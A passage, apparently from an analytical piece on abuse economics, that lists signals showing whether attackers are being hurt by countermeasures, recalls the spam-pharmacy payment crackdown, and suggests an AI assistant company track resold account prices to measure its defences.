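| Stolen or fake accounts become more expensive | Demand for them has risen |
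| Attackers complain to one another about lost income | They may be exaggerating, or blaming the wrong cause |
| They adopt riskier or less convenient methods | The new methods may turn out to be just as profitable |
| They turn away their own customers to avoid detection | They may be keeping only the most profitable ones |
| Shared ways around a safeguard stop working sooner | Attackers may be keeping the best methods private |

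Several of these appeared together in the spam trade. Pharmacies disguised their transactions, some accepted orders only from existing customers, and in March 2012 one advertiser wrote on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". A single forum post is weak evidence, but these posts agreed with what the researchers found when they tried to buy.

The assistant company can run similar checks by regularly buying access to its own service from resellers. It should record the price, how long each account lasts and how many accounts are for sale. If the price rises while fewer accounts are for sale, they have probably become more expensive to supply. If more are for sale, demand has probably grown. Once resold access costs as much as an ordinary subscription, most buyers will have no reason to choose it unless the company refuses to serve them.
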